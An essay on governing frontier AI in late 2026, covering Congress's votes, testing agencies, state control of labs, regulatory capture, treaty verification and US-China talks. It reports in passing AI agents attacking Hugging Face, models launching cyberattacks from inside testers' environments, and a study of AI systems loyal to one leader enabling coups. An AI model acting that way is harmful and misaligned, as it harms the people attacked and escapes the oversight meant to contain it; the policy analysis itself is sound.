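In November voters elected a Congress that is more likely to act. According to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026), Democrats will have a 56–44 Senate majority from January, and by 17 November they had gained 42 seats in the House. NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) reports that NBC projected Democrats would win at least 255 of the 435 House seats.

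A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, four Republicans would be enough. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, if they have 255 House seats, 35 Republican representatives. After the election, Trump said, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us" (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026).

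Democrats may not all want the same law. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development without waiting for 2027. Her fellow Democrat Lori Trahan co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would halt a model only if officials found an imminent danger.

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that 67 would be hard to reach without weakening it until it was of little use. He suggests that in the meantime Congress could pass measures both parties already like, such as making labs protect their models from Chinese spies, and put money for AI regulators into a defence or budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Senators could reject unsuitable nominees, and committees could make lab staff testify under oath about the models they are training and any embarrassing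 safety tests they kept private. But Wiblin doesn't expect any of this to slow the race enough.

Wiblin guesses that only another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, would change Trump's mind or produce a two-thirds majority. A law passed after such a shock might be bad. He predicts that the typical legislator involved would know much less about AI than those who work on it now, and that a furious public might want to see the companies suffer. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation before then.

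### Who would do the regulating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small team in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. Wiblin expects it to become the home of American AI regulation. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it for 2026, and it has dozens of staff. The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million (roughly $87 million) a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Britain was spending nearly nine times as much on its specialist testers as the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. American intelligence agencies and national laboratories can also test models, so the real gap is smaller.

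Even the British institute is small next to a lab. In November, Anthropic was moving about as many people to safety and security work as the institute had on its whole technical staff in 2025.

Money would help governments hire, but it wouldn't give them access to the models. Both institutes depend largely on companies being willing to let them test new systems, and they recruit from the same small group of experts as the labs do. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes how the Trump administration decided whether to accept the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Over several rounds of negotiation, Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, the filters that detect and refuse dangerous requests, so the officials were learning about the product from the company that made it while they were judging it.

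Expertise doesn't prevent every mistake. Leicht says Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the British institute's testing environments, much as models have done inside the labs.

Sebastian Mallaby, in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, thinks the right system is easy to describe. A federal authority would test every frontier model before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and keep dangerous ones off the market. In his view, political will has been lacking, and without such a system the government improvised. Its June order affected Anthropic but not a similarly powerful model from OpenAI.

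Koonin is less confident in safety tests. People can use one model for many different tasks, and the technology changes quickly, so a model could pass every test and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to test for. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't justify selling a model that fails them.

Aviation, Mallaby's other example, shows both the weakness and the value of a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing for information, and the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But the agency then grounded the planes in the United States for 20 months, which no Boeing engineer could have done. With AI, officials may not get a second chance after an accident, so they need the right to see records and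 question staff before one happens.

### How control over AI could concentrate power

Leicht's main argument is that the US government will take control of frontier AI without anyone having planned it. States have always tried to keep the most dangerous weapons in their own hands, and AI could eventually put such weapons on anyone's computer. Security officials reasonably ask the labs whether criminals can train the safeguards out of a downloaded model, or whether a foreign company could copy a model by collecting its answers. The labs can usually reply only that such things are unlikely or would take time. That won't satisfy an intelligence agency, so each such reply gives the government a reason to take a little more control.

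Officials can start to control the labs without a new law by telling them that they want a say in decisions affecting security. The labs agree, partly because they fear something worse. They also depend on the government's goodwill, while the government depends on them for its strategic advantage and a rising stock market. Leicht thinks this control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips, watch for new competitors and stay ahead of them.

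The most frightening possibility is a president who commands both the armed forces and the AI companies. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems loyal to one leader could do the work of these soldiers and officials, so their refusal would no longer be a check on the leader.

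American forces are already moving towards more autonomous weapons. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military, but neither has passed. A rule requiring a human to approve each major action would not remove this danger, because that human could be one of the president's loyalists.

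Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and that the government will intervene. He wants intelligence agencies to share the resulting power with civilian agencies, the president to share it with Congress, and the government to share it with outside organisations. His argument is stronger against improvised control, such as the June order, than against a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would give the company a hearing and access to the courts.

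The power to stop a model is also less dangerous than the power to use one. But an official can use the first to gain the second by threatening to halt a company's best model unless it accepts military work. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this because it refused the Pentagon's terms only months before the June order, although no public evidence connects the order to the refusal. A law can make such threats harder to carry out by setting the same published standard for every lab and letting a judge check whether officials followed it.

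Leaving the labs alone wouldn't disperse power either. A handful of chief executives would keep it, and nobody elected them.

### Rules that suit the companies

Critics of the labs worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford the testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic recommend. The rules could then protect those companies from smaller rivals and from developers of open-weight models.

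Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, made a related complaint to the UN Security Council in September. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff from using those models for defence, so they used an open Chinese model. He thinks the greater risk is that a few companies and countries will control AI.

Legislators can respond by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a company that can afford such a run can also afford an evaluator. An exemption addresses the complaint about start-ups better than the one about open models. If regulators require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no developer can comply after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governments would have to decide whether the protection was worth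 losing such open models, and Delangue's experience is a reason not to ban all of them.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. OpenAI has worked against state proposals for mandatory audits, and Anthropic's draft bill set a higher burden of proof than critics wanted. A company that hoped to drive out competitors would more likely ask for expensive rules. So it makes sense to judge each bill by what it would force its corporate supporters to do, and to let people who don't depend on the labs for money help write it. Rejecting regulation because the labs support it would leave them mostly regulating themselves, as they do now.

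### What one country's restraint does to the others

Mallaby describes American policy as a trilemma. Policymakers want to stay ahead of China, reassure an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these aims partly conflict. For example, a strict licensing law might reassure the public but slow the labs that keep America ahead. He claims that piecemeal measures won't reconcile the three aims, though he doesn't claim that the aims are completely incompatible.

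If the United States alone stopped training more powerful models, customers and investors could turn to foreign developers, and some researchers would follow. In June, Mallaby estimated that Chinese labs were about eight months behind American ones. A longer pause would give China the most capable models, and the world would still face the danger that Americans had paused to avoid.

A shorter pause, such as the few months Geoffrey Irving suggests before a particularly dangerous training run, would fit within an eight-month lead. Chinese developers might also take longer than eight months to catch up, since some of their progress may come from copying American models. A pause would leave them fewer new models to copy, provided that the labs also prevented theft. Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing model weights, in which case a pause without better security would be much less useful.

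Mallaby also doubts that a country wins by reaching AGI first. Companies and armies still have to build data centres, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade people to use the technology. If he is right, falling a few months behind at the frontier harms America less than its politicians fear. But he gave his interview before METR published its evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A lead might matter more if it lets a lab improve its models faster and faster.

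He thinks that slowing every lab down would probably take an agreement between the United States and China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still describes the relationship mainly as a race. Frudd reports that Bessent told CNBC in November, "We must stay ahead."

### Could anyone check?

Koonin argues that an agreement to limit AI would be much harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, and inspectors can visit the plants and count the material. Satellites and seismic sensors can reveal more. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. AI runs on ordinary commercial chips, and people can copy a finished model in seconds.

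He thinks national self-interest makes the problem worse. States keep agreements only while compliance requires little sacrifice, and powerful AI offers military advantages as well as money. A democracy would tend to comply openly, while an authoritarian state could pretend to comply. AI also has many more peaceful uses than nuclear weapons, so a government would be asking doctors, farmers and teachers to give something up, and he doubts any government could maintain such restraint for long. He would rather make society more resilient and the leading labs more transparent.

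Carlsmith, writing in a personal capacity while employed by Anthropic, is more hopeful about restraint. He points out that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power, which comes from a very specific supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. The governments involved could therefore make it much harder for anyone else to build a frontier model. Mallaby agrees that the clusters of chips are large and visible enough to regulate.

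Koonin's example supports them more than he intends. He says nobody outside could tell whether a rented cluster was forecasting the weather or training a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. But that isn't a frontier model. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, a sixteenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A three-month run at the threshold would need around 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

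Governments have a good chance of finding a building full of that many chips. Knowing what the chips are doing is harder, as Koonin says, and better methods may let developers train equally dangerous models with fewer chips. An agreement that stopped all large training runs would be the simplest to check. But Carlsmith wants alignment research to continue during a slowdown, and inspectors might struggle to tell that research from forbidden work. They also couldn't do much about a dangerous model that people had already copied.

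Chips also give the United States something to bargain with, though people disagree about how to use it. Wiblin thinks stricter export controls would put Washington in a stronger position if it ever wanted a treaty. Mallaby would consider selling China more chips in return for help keeping the most dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. This bargaining power may not last. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may buy, because it is building its own supply chain. Bessent thinks that supply chain is probably many years behind.

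Carlsmith thinks the race between the two countries may be closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In one of his examples, there is a 50% chance of human extinction if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that believed those numbers could have good reason to hold back if its rival did. But he worries that an international agreement could concentrate power by putting AI development in very few hands.

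### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to dispose of them once a system of international control was working. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the terms to a UN commission. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

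The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan in December by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet agreement. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

An AI treaty would raise the same argument about who goes first. A US proposal to freeze AI at its present level would also preserve an American lead. China could reasonably ask for something in return, and Roytburg says looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Each side would also fear that inspectors were spies.

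Less ambitious nuclear agreements worked better. Mallaby's model for AI is the later bargain that let countries have civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections and promised not to build weapons. Governments agreed to create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. That is an encouraging precedent for rivals who distrust each other, but the treaty came 22 years after Baruch's speech, and people who expect AI to automate its own research in 2027 think they have less time than that.

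### What the United States and China have agreed

In late September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that their countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After Xi's visit that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that it said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

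Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that the written statements from the talks didn't include the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Neither has publicly defined a major military action.

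The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report by the state newspaper Global Times, Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

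Neither government has yet agreed to train a model more slowly. They have agreed to the easy things, as Koonin would probably point out. Easy agreements can still be useful, because an incident channel gives officials practice at telling each other the truth about accidents. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and within two months they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, which had taken years to negotiate, but the two show that modest arrangements and real limits can come from the same period of fear.

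### One government or several

The claim that only national governments can restrain frontier AI needs qualifying, because a limit that lasts longer than the American lead would require governments to act together. The US government alone could stop OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from starting a particular training run, and it could probably impose a pause of a few months without losing that lead. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a real difference.

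Limits in the United States and China would be enough to cover most of the leading labs, and the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could help keep other labs from taking their place. The United States doesn't have to wait for China before passing a law. It can't credibly promise China a limit on training if it has no clear power to impose that limit on its own labs.
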